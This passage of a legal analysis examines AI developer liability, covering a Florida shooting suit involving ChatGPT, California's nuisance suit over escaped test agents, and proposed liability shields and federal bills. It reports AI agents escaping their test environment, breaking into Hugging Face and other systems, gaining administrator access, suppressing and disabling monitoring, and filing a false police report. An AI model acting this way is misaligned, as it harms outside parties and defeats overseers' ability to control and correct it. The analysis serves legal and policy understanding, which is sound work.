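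Her case is stronger where she objects to how OpenAI handled the account. Failing to review a conversation, or continuing to serve a user who has revealed a criminal plan, is not obviously expression. But a plaintiff cannot turn a complaint about words into one about design just by relabeling it. If the proposed safer design is a model that refuses to give the same information, the court must still decide whether the law may require that refusal.

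The hospital would have less difficulty. Courts have treated computer code as speech but have let the government regulate what the code does, and the hospital would be suing over code that shut down its network, not over an idea the code conveyed.

### Does Section 230 cover text the model writes?

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, no provider of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a social media post can therefore usually sue the author but not the platform. The law does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

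Joshi's lawyers argue against this defense in advance. They say that ChatGPT reasons and converses with its users, unlike a passive store of other people's posts, and that OpenAI is responsible for the material it used to train the model. The first point is stronger. During a Supreme Court argument in another case in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so would not be protected. He made the remark while questioning a lawyer, so it is not binding.

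OpenAI could reply that the model learned from text other people wrote, and that the user's question prompted each answer. That argument would work best when ChatGPT searches the web and reproduces a passage from a page. It is unconvincing when the model writes an original paragraph, because no other person wrote that text and the user accused of using it supplied only a question.

OpenAI's two defenses conflict because it has to argue under Section 230 that the answers were other people's information, but would prefer to argue under the First Amendment that they were its own expression. In *Anderson*, a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against TikTok, holding that Section 230 does not protect a platform's recommendations if they are its own speech. OpenAI can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information. Joshi has the opposite problem, because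 proving that OpenAI created the answers makes it easier for the company to call them speech.

### Did the shooter's crime break the chain?

OpenAI's most natural defense is that the gunman's decision to kill people was a superseding cause. But Florida courts do not treat every crime as one. As in the rental-car case, they ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of act, and often leave the answer to a jury.

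Joshi will argue that OpenAI's rules against violent use show it foresaw people planning violence with ChatGPT. The rules prove general foresight, which a Florida court may accept for duty, but they are weaker evidence on proximate cause, where the court looks at the particular events. *Boynton* is another obstacle because it held that a psychiatrist who had examined a dangerous patient owed the victim no warning. A court may therefore hesitate to require one from a company whose software had exchanged messages with a stranger. Joshi can answer that psychiatrists must keep patients' confidences and cannot predict violence well, whereas OpenAI could have refused Ikner's requests or suspended his account without telling anyone.

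In a 1997 case about a shooting in a store's parking lot, Florida's highest court held that a negligent company cannot reduce its share of the damages by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. Later legislation changed that rule for some suits against property owners. If the rule still covers other defendants, a jury that found OpenAI even modestly at fault could leave it owing much or all of the award, since Ikner is unlikely to have much money.

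### What did ChatGPT add?

Even without those defenses, Joshi must show that her husband would probably have lived if OpenAI had acted with reasonable care or sold a safer product. Showing that Ikner used ChatGPT while planning the attack is not enough.

The information claim is the hardest to prove. Explanations of how common guns work are easy to find, and the guns belonged to someone in Ikner's family. The closest match between an answer and the crime is that the attack began during the hours ChatGPT had allegedly named, but as an FSU student, Ikner probably already knew that the student union was busy at lunchtime. Part of the gun advice cannot have caused a death, because by Joshi's own account the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner switched to a handgun.

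Her lawyers could argue that ChatGPT saved him time and gave him confidence by collecting answers he would otherwise have had to find separately. To prove this, they would need evidence that he had tried and failed to learn something elsewhere, or that he changed his plan after an answer. The logs may contain such evidence. An expert could also compare ChatGPT's answers with what an ordinary web search would have returned on the same day.

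The claim that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner avoids the problem that the information it gave him was public, since a search engine provides information without forming a relationship with the user. But the claim requires proof of Ikner's state of mind. The plaintiffs would want to show that his intentions hardened during the conversations and that he hadn't already decided when he began asking about shootings. His testimony might help or hurt them, and he would have an obvious motive to blame the chatbot.

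Joshi's claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone depends on whether a better system would have flagged the conversations, a reviewer would have taken them seriously and told the police, and the police would have stopped Ikner in time. If, to use invented figures, each step was 70% likely given the one before it, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is below the "more likely than not" standard. At 80% each, the chance is about 51%, which barely meets it. Juries seldom multiply probabilities, but OpenAI's lawyers can make the same point by questioning each step.

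The timing of the warning signs therefore matters. If the chats were already alarming a month before the attack, when Ikner allegedly discussed several school shootings, the police would have had time to visit him and his family might have locked up the guns. But questions about school shootings are also common among people who never hurt anyone. The most alarming questions apparently came within a day of the attack, when a reviewer would have had only hours to act.

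The hospital would find causation easier to prove. If the developer's logs tied the code to the group, the hospital's experts could test whether programmers of similar skill could write it without the model. The developer would have a good defense if they could write it in an afternoon, but if they needed months or never managed it, the hospital could show that the model made the attack possible or much faster. The developer's five-week-old flag would also have given it far more time to intervene than the final questions in Ikner's logs gave OpenAI.

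## California v. OpenAI: public nuisance claims against an AI developer

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, calling the company's testing a public nuisance. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) Florida had made its own nuisance claim against OpenAI in June, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to users and their communities. California's claim is the stronger of the two, largely because it does not involve misuse, since no customer had asked for the attack.

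### What California alleges

OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company omits or removes them while training and testing new models. This may be a sensible way to learn what a model can do if the model cannot reach anyone outside. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

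About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack and carried out about 17,600 actions, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. The state says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had been looking for answers to their test tasks.

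The state also alleges that in May and June, agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki. It says other agents got into a foreign government's health database, and some gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it has publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). Rijo notes that the complaint's figure covers every loss of control, and that the state describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. An agent that strays inside OpenAI's own network has not yet harmed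 the public, although it may show that a later incident could.

The suit followed months of investigation. The state subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, each side must hand over relevant evidence, which will give the state another chance to get the full list of incidents.

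OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI's steps since July included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

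Other labs have had the same problem. Four days before California sued, several advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business over similar incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups did not plead public nuisance, probably because private plaintiffs can seldom bring that claim. The other labs' incidents would not excuse OpenAI, just as a factory that pollutes a river can't defend itself by pointing to the factories upstream.

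### The deception claim and its price

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured its customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Those assurances are more specific than a slogan about safety, so OpenAI will have trouble dismissing them as puffery. It has a better argument that they did not matter to customers, since someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care how securely the company tests its models.

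The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it has named. The total depends on what a court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number alleged | Maximum penalty for both entities |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce a much larger penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of about 240,000 deceptive communications. But Florida's lawyers put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, and $88 million is about 0.01% of that. Court orders on how the company tests its models would probably affect it more than the penalties.

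### The public right in each case

California law defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that definition poorly on its own because it resembles a burglary at one company, so the state relies on the danger to everybody else. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

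Anyone with a computer network already pays for protection against ordinary hackers, so the state must show that the tests added a substantial danger. RubyGems may be its most useful example. The library suspended new registrations from May 12 to May 16, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. Closing a shared resource to newcomers for several days is a little like blocking a road. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents, and not somebody else's spam, caused the suspension.

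Florida claims a much broader right. The Florida Attorney General's Office defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health" and alleges interference with public health, safety and peace. The harms it lists are self-harm, violence, eating disorders, AI addiction and cognitive decline, particularly among teenagers. These are injuries to individuals, even if thousands of people suffer them. The Illinois and Oklahoma judges thought that a large number of private injuries does not amount to a public one, and Florida gives little reason for a court to disagree. Its nuisance count also relies on the nine counts before it to explain what OpenAI did wrong, so it will weaken if they fail.

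### Control, cause and remedy

| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the thing that did the harm? | OpenAI ran the agents in its own research environment | OpenAI runs ChatGPT, but users decide what to do with its answers |
| What came between the company and the harm? | No other person's decision | Often a user's decision, sometimes a crime |
| What does the state want? | An end to the nuisance, restoration or surrender of profits, and civil penalties | Court orders, damages, civil penalties, and money for the state's costs and for abatement |

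OpenAI could hardly avoid liability by arguing that it had lost control of its agents, just as a chemical plant is not excused because its tank leaked. In California, a defendant can be liable for creating or helping to create a nuisance even if it does not control it. In 2017, a state appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier while knowing the danger, although the paint had long been on other people's walls.

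Florida's law is less favorable to the state. Miami-Dade County sued the gun industry in 1999, and the trial judge dismissed the case, holding that a company is not liable for a nuisance unless it controls the activity that creates it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2001. OpenAI would use that ruling to argue that it does not control the people who harm themselves or others after talking to ChatGPT. Florida would answer that OpenAI, unlike a gun maker, takes part in every use of its product.

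California's remedy also suits its claim better than Florida's does. A judge could order OpenAI to keep test models off the internet, have staff watch the tests, and report every escape to the state within days. These orders all concern the company's own premises and employees. Making OpenAI give up profits would be harder, because it was not selling the experimental models and someone would have to calculate what it had earned from testing them carelessly. Florida wants money to abate a nuisance of addiction and mental decline, so its judge might have to price a list of public programs, as Judge Balkman did in Oklahoma.

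### No outside criminal

The gun suits usually failed because a criminal's act came between the company's conduct and the victim's injury. In 2005 an appeals court ended a suit by several California cities and counties against gun makers and distributors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' sales practices caused guns to reach criminals. Bonta doesn't have to prove a similar link, because OpenAI built the models, set the tasks, chose the test environment and started the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

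OpenAI might argue that the agents' behavior was the superseding cause. An agent is not a person who can commit a crime, so the company would have to compare its behavior to an unforeseeable natural event, such as a flood far beyond any on record. The state has prepared for this argument by calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and noting that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Pusateri's remark that every major lab has identified the problem could help the state, depending on when they identified it. The incidents alleged in May and June are important because what OpenAI knew before July matters most.

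OpenAI's better defenses are that its conduct was reasonable and that the danger is not continuing. California courts weigh the harm a defendant does against the usefulness of its conduct. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful, and a developer that never did it would put the public at greater risk. The state would answer that OpenAI could have had the same benefit from a properly sealed test.

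### What a win would not decide

A California court ruling that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance would help the hospital in the running example only a little. The developer would argue that California's case concerned OpenAI's own conduct, whereas the hospital was attacked by criminals who paid for accounts and asked for malicious code. The ruling would not establish that a developer owes a duty to a customer's victim, or that a customer's crime is foreseeable enough to leave the developer liable.

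Some parts of the case would carry over to a suit over the hospital attack. If the court accepted a public right to reasonably safe computer networks, an attorney general could answer the objection that the attack harmed only private interests. Evidence about how OpenAI monitors its agents might also show what monitoring of customers is feasible, although monitoring a company's own tests doesn't raise the privacy problems of reading customers' conversations.

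A case would fall between the two if a customer asked an agent to collect public information about hospitals and the agent broke into a hospital's computer system to get it. The hospital could use much of California's argument, because again no criminal is involved. But the customer chose to run the agent, and the developer would have applied the safeguards that it removes for testing. The argument about the developer's own experiments also applies to a downloadable model before its release. Once other people are running their own copies, the developer's position is again like the gun maker's.

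British Columbia's suit against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting concerns misuse more directly. The province alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times. A Canadian ruling would not bind an American court but might persuade one.

### Nuisance claims against social media companies

The closest American rulings on digital products come from suits over social media, and they resemble Florida's case more than California's. School districts blame apps such as Instagram and TikTok for a mental health crisis among students and want the companies to pay for counselors and other costs. In June 2024 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, in Los Angeles, dismissed the claims of more than 150 districts because their losses derived from injuries to students. That autumn Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, let most of the negligence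 and nuisance claims proceed in a group of suits with nearly the same allegations.

The results in 2026 favored the plaintiffs but decided little about nuisance. New Mexico's verdict against Meta rested on a consumer-protection law, and the judge kept the state's nuisance claim to decide without a jury. The Los Angeles verdict was for negligence. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August created no precedent. The states' large joint suit against the company, filed in 2023, relied mainly on consumer-protection and children's privacy laws, so the settlement helps the eight states now suing OpenAI over its marketing more than it helps Florida's nuisance count.

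These cases show that a nuisance claim can get past the start of a lawsuit even when no physical product is involved. They also suggest that a company might settle such a claim because thousands of school districts could bring the same one.

### Regulation by lawsuit

The usual objection to such suits is that they let a judge regulate an industry without a vote. The Florida appeals court raised this objection against Miami-Dade County, which it accused of trying to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary." A San Francisco judge who told OpenAI how to test its models would be writing safety rules from the evidence in one dispute, and those rules would bind OpenAI but not its competitors. California's legislature has also passed a law on advanced AI, SB 53, and chose not to prescribe methods of containment.

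The reply is that abatement is meant for ongoing dangers. A judge who orders a plant to repair a leaking tank isn't legislating for the chemical industry, and can change the order when the plant installs a better tank. California nuisance law exempts conduct that a statute expressly authorizes, but SB 53 does not authorize anyone to let test agents onto other people's computers. On this view, the legislature set a minimum standard and left the older law in place.

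That reply is fairly convincing for California's request, provided the order stays close to the failures the state proves. It is less convincing for Florida's, because Florida asks a court to declare the marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance. A judge who took that literally would be deciding whether millions of Floridians may use ChatGPT.

California must still show that the danger continues. It can cite OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research a month later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both and may fairly object that the state is using its openness against it, though the state argues that it disclosed too little. If OpenAI can prove that its new safeguards work, the judge may find nothing left to abate,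 and the state would mainly have its claims for penalties and profits.

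## Proposed liability shields for AI developers

OpenAI has no statute like the PLCAA to stop the suits by California and Florida. Several proposals would have given AI developers some similar protection. An Illinois bill would have shielded them from liability for the largest disasters. The White House asked Congress to stop states from punishing developers for other people's crimes, and a Senate bill would protect developers when doctors and lawyers rely on a model. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and several newer ones in Congress would make developers easier to sue.

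### Which harms SB 3444 covered

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the Illinois bill in February 2026. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions. A developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing power. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model isn't a developer, so victims of a disaster could still sue that business even if the bill shields the company that trained the model.

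A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would therefore have covered misuse only if it involved those weapons. The hospital could still sue, because its loss was too small and criminals directed the attack.

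The results are odd when the facts change slightly. In these invented cases the developer was careless but not reckless and met the bill's other conditions:

| Event | Does the shield apply? |
|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to shut down one hospital, costing $40 million | No |
| Criminals use it to shut down 40 hospitals, costing $1.6 billion | No, because people directed the attacks |
| An AI agent, acting alone, does $900 million of damage to computer systems | No |
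| An AI agent, acting alone, does $1.1 billion of damage | Yes |
| A terrorist uses a model to make nerve gas that kills 99 people | No, unless it also seriously injures someone |
| The same gas kills 100 people | Yes |

The developer could owe $900 million for the smaller agent disaster and nothing for the larger one. Defendants usually argue that the plaintiff has exaggerated the damage, but this developer would have a reason to argue that the victims underestimated it. California's SB 53 counts only deaths and damage from a single incident. SB 3444 has no such limit, so a developer might also try to combine many smaller attacks to pass $1 billion.

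### What a developer had to publish

To qualify, a developer had to publish two documents. The first was a safety and security protocol covering seven topics, including testing, risk thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights, and monitoring of deployed models. The second was a transparency report, issued when the model was released, that summarized the test results and what the developer had done about the risks. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details from both.

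The bill set no minimum standard for the protocol. The protocol had to explain "whether and how" the developer would use outside testers, so a developer could qualify by writing that it would not use any. The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release of the frontier model." A court might infer a duty to keep following it after release, though the wording suggests otherwise. A developer that promised to monitor its users and stopped a month after release could argue that it had met the shield's requirements.

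Most large developers could have qualified with little extra work. The bill treated a developer with a similar protocol as compliant if it accepted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, or let a federal agency test its models on specified terms. Compliance with another state's similar law also counted, so the largest developers could have gained immunity in Illinois through paperwork that California's SB 53 already required.

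A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would lose the protection. Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, while a negligent company may have failed to notice the risk. Suppose a developer's monitoring flagged a user who asked how to make nerve gas, nobody looked at the flag for five weeks, and the gas killed 100 people. Leaving the flag unread would probably be negligence, so the shield would still protect the developer. If a manager had read the flag and done nothing, the victims' families could argue that the developer was reckless.

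### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics

OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a shift for a company that had mostly resisted bills it disliked. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI told *Wired* the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

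Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That overstates its effect, because the bill left liability for most harms unchanged. Anthropic instead supported the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would require developers of advanced models and large chatbot providers to publish a public safety and child protection plan and comply with it. The attorney general would set up a way to report safety incidents. According to Munis, developers would also be liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. That provision would matter in the suicide cases but not in the hospital's case.

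Two law professors criticized SB 3444 to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not typically consider a company's state of mind when it carries on a highly dangerous activity. That is true of activities such as blasting, for which courts impose strict liability, but no court has put AI development in that category, and most misuse suits depend on negligence. Her stronger, practical point is that proving a developer acted intentionally or recklessly would be very hard, so few victims could use the exception. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to widen liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible," because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

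The bill missed a deadline without ever reaching a committee vote, and on May 22 the Senate returned it to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 was also still in the Senate that month. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both companies supported and which the Daily Herald compared to the California and New York laws. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires outside audits starting in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorney general can enforce it, so victims cannot sue under it.

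### The White House framework and S. 2081

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) is a set of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. One is that states should not be able to penalize AI developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. This is the closest AI proposal to the PLCAA, because it covers misuse of any kind or scale and sets no conditions on the developer.

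How many lawsuits the White House's wording would bar depends on the word "penalize." The word ordinarily refers to fines, so the hospital could still sue for its $40 million. But the Supreme Court has sometimes treated damages as a form of state control over a company, as in *Riegel*, the medical device case, where a ban on additional state "requirements" also barred many injury suits. If Congress used the White House's wording without defining "penalize," developers would argue that an award to the hospital penalizes them for the group's crime.

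California's suit over OpenAI's tests should survive either reading, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. The eight states' deceptive marketing claims should also survive, because the framework would let states keep enforcing consumer protection laws and general laws against fraud. Florida's claims over the shooting at Florida State University would be much more vulnerable.

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced S. 2081, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, in June 2025. The bill would protect a developer from civil suits over a model's mistakes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. If a doctor prescribed a wrong dose that a model had suggested, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

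In return, the developer would have to publish the instructions that govern the model's behavior and a model card describing how it trained and tested the model. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known failures and keep that information up to date. The shield would not cover fraud, recklessness, willful misconduct or knowing misrepresentation.

The idea resembles the rule in drug cases that a manufacturer usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. The opioid cases show the danger of relying on the professional, since some Oklahoma doctors testified that Johnson & Johnson had misled them. S. 2081 would still allow a suit over deliberate deception, but a developer that carelessly overlooked a failure would be safer, because it would have to disclose only the failures it knows about.

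Dean Ball's 2025 paper on private governance proposes a shield with stricter conditions. Government would license private bodies to set standards for AI developers. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse.

| Shield | What it bars | What the company must do in return | Which claims survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCAA, in force since 2005 | Suits by victims or governments over criminal misuse of guns | Almost nothing | Six exceptions, including negligent entrustment by sellers and knowing violations of gun laws |
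| SB 3444, stalled | Liability for the largest disasters involving certain weapons or a model acting alone | Publish two safety documents and follow its own protocol until release | Smaller harms, cyberattacks directed by people, reckless or intentional conduct |
| White House framework, a recommendation | State penalties for a third party's unlawful use of a model | Nothing | General state laws on fraud and consumer protection, and perhaps private suits for damages |
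| S. 2081, not enacted | Suits over a model's errors in a licensed professional's work | Publish technical documents and disclose known failures | Other uses of the model, fraud, recklessness |
| Ball's proposal | Tort suits over customers' misuse | Join a licensed private body and meet its standards | Claims that do not depend on a customer's misuse |

If Congress copied the PLCAA's exceptions for AI, the hospital could try a negligent entrustment claim, because the developer supplied the group directly and had a warning about its accounts. The White House's proposal has no such exception, so on the broad reading it would give developers more protection than gun dealers have.

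### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has not displaced state law on AI, and a president cannot do so by executive order. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for the recommendations that became the March framework. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that has contested every such federal move since, maintains that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is true of presidents, but an agency can sometimes preempt state law if Congress has given it the authority.

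The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would replace state rules on advanced AI with one federal set. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, promoted it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork." An earlier draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

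Under the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor, who would have to describe any material departures from the developer's own safety framework. The developer would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation would go to the government, but victims could use the audit report in their own lawsuits. If it recorded that the developer regularly left serious alerts unread, a hospital suing the developer would have evidence of breach before requesting any internal emails.

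Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would set a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care might help the hospital with the hardest part of its negligence claim, but only if Congress let private victims rely on it.

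Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a draft bill, which *Politico* published on October 16. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that it would override laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, much as the FRONTIER Act would, but leave child safety laws alone. The bill would not give developers immunity. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If that description is right, the hospital could still sue for negligence.

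The draft would do more to limit what a state judge could order. According to Hashim, Anthropic wrote it to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A state attorney general who won a public nuisance case might then be unable to have a dangerous model taken offline, which is the purpose of abatement. Under the draft, the federal government could ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The court would have to weigh the harm to the developer and its users from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the court would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

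*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino called the language on state law "not precise enough" and that the company promised to rewrite it. Precise wording matters for liability. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI regulation, an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website warned that the ban could block wrongful-death suits, because the Supreme Court has counted common law and product liability claims as regulation. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A clause expressly preserving tort claims would avoid the problem.

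Any federal bill that has not passed will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Those bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

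### Bills that would widen liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People harmed by a defective design or a missing warning could sue the developer, and so could the federal and state attorneys general. States could keep stronger protections. The act would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, but not how courts should treat a deliberate criminal who gets exactly what he asked for, which is the hospital's main difficulty with a design claim. The Illinois General Assembly considered a similar state bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, has also drafted model bills that would widen liability.

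Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in the fall of 2026 that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Their bill responds to the kind of incident behind California's suit. A week later, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties such as the hospital to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

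Trahan is also a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently sees no contradiction between one national set of safety rules and wider liability. The two are reasonably compatible. A developer could fairly complain if fifty states required fifty different safety reports, but companies that sell nationwide have long been subject to negligence suits in every state.

### Would liability make developers careful or secretive?

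Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that courts should ease the burden on some plaintiffs, but he also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The two positions can be consistent even though easier suits mean more liability, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A developer can run a $1 million test on a new model. There is a 20% chance that the model has a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm to other people, and fixing the flaw would cost $30 million. Testing the model and fixing any flaw would therefore cost the developer $7 million on average and prevent an average of $20 million in harm. If the developer doesn't run the test, its cost depends on how often victims can prove that it should have:

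| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing | $7 million |
| Ordinary negligence, where victims win 10% of the time because no records exist | $2 million | $7 million |
| Courts presume fault if the developer did not test, and victims win 80% of the time | $16 million | $7 million |

Under ordinary negligence, the developer saves money by not testing. If it tested, found the flaw and did not fix it, the test results would be the victims' best evidence. Easing the burden of proof only for victims of developers that did not test reverses this incentive. If courts also eased it for victims of developers that tested carefully, developers would have less reason to test.

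SB 3444 would have made this problem worse in one respect. A developer would have lost the shield by being reckless, and recklessness depends on knowledge, so a company that had not discovered a danger would have been better protected from liability than one that had. The protocol was meant to prevent this by committing the developer to testing, but the developer would have chosen the tests.

Congress could protect developers' investigations of safety failures without shielding them from liability for the harm. Federal courts already refuse to admit a later repair as proof of negligence, so a company can fix a product without admitting fault. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress could similarly keep a developer's prompt report of a safety failure out of evidence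 while letting victims prove the failure in other ways.

Ball objects more broadly that tort law is a poor main tool for governing frontier model development. The opioid litigation supports him on predictability, since a West Virginia judge cleared some of the same distributors that a Baltimore jury held responsible for similar conduct. Results like these would give a developer little guidance on whether to release a model.

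But that is an argument for adding regulation, and it doesn't by itself justify removing the lawsuits. Ball answers that the private bodies would supply the rules, so suits over misuse would no longer be necessary. The main doubt is the quality of those bodies. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that the outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available." Ball's bodies would need a license, which helps, but developers could still choose among them. His plan would also leave the hospital with a $40 million loss and nobody to sue but the criminals, unless the law required developers to pay into a fund, as vaccine makers do.

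No study has measured how immunity affects spending on AI safety, so the gun and drug evidence bears on these arguments only indirectly. Guns are the closer comparison because neither gun makers nor AI developers have a regulator that requires as much testing as the FDA does. However, the PLCAA's effect on gun design is unknown.

In the medical device studies, the link between public malfunction reports and lawsuits supports Ramakrishnan's warning about disclosure. But the rise in safety patents during litigation is hard to reconcile with the idea that liability mainly discourages companies from looking for safety problems.

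Michigan's immunity for drug makers, which mostly affected who could recover money, is probably the best guide to what SB 3444 would have done. Illinois has under 4% of the country's population, and a developer would be unlikely to redesign its safety testing for one state. A federal shield on the White House's terms would apply in every state, as the PLCAA does, and would give a developer much more reason to reconsider what it spends on preventing misuse.
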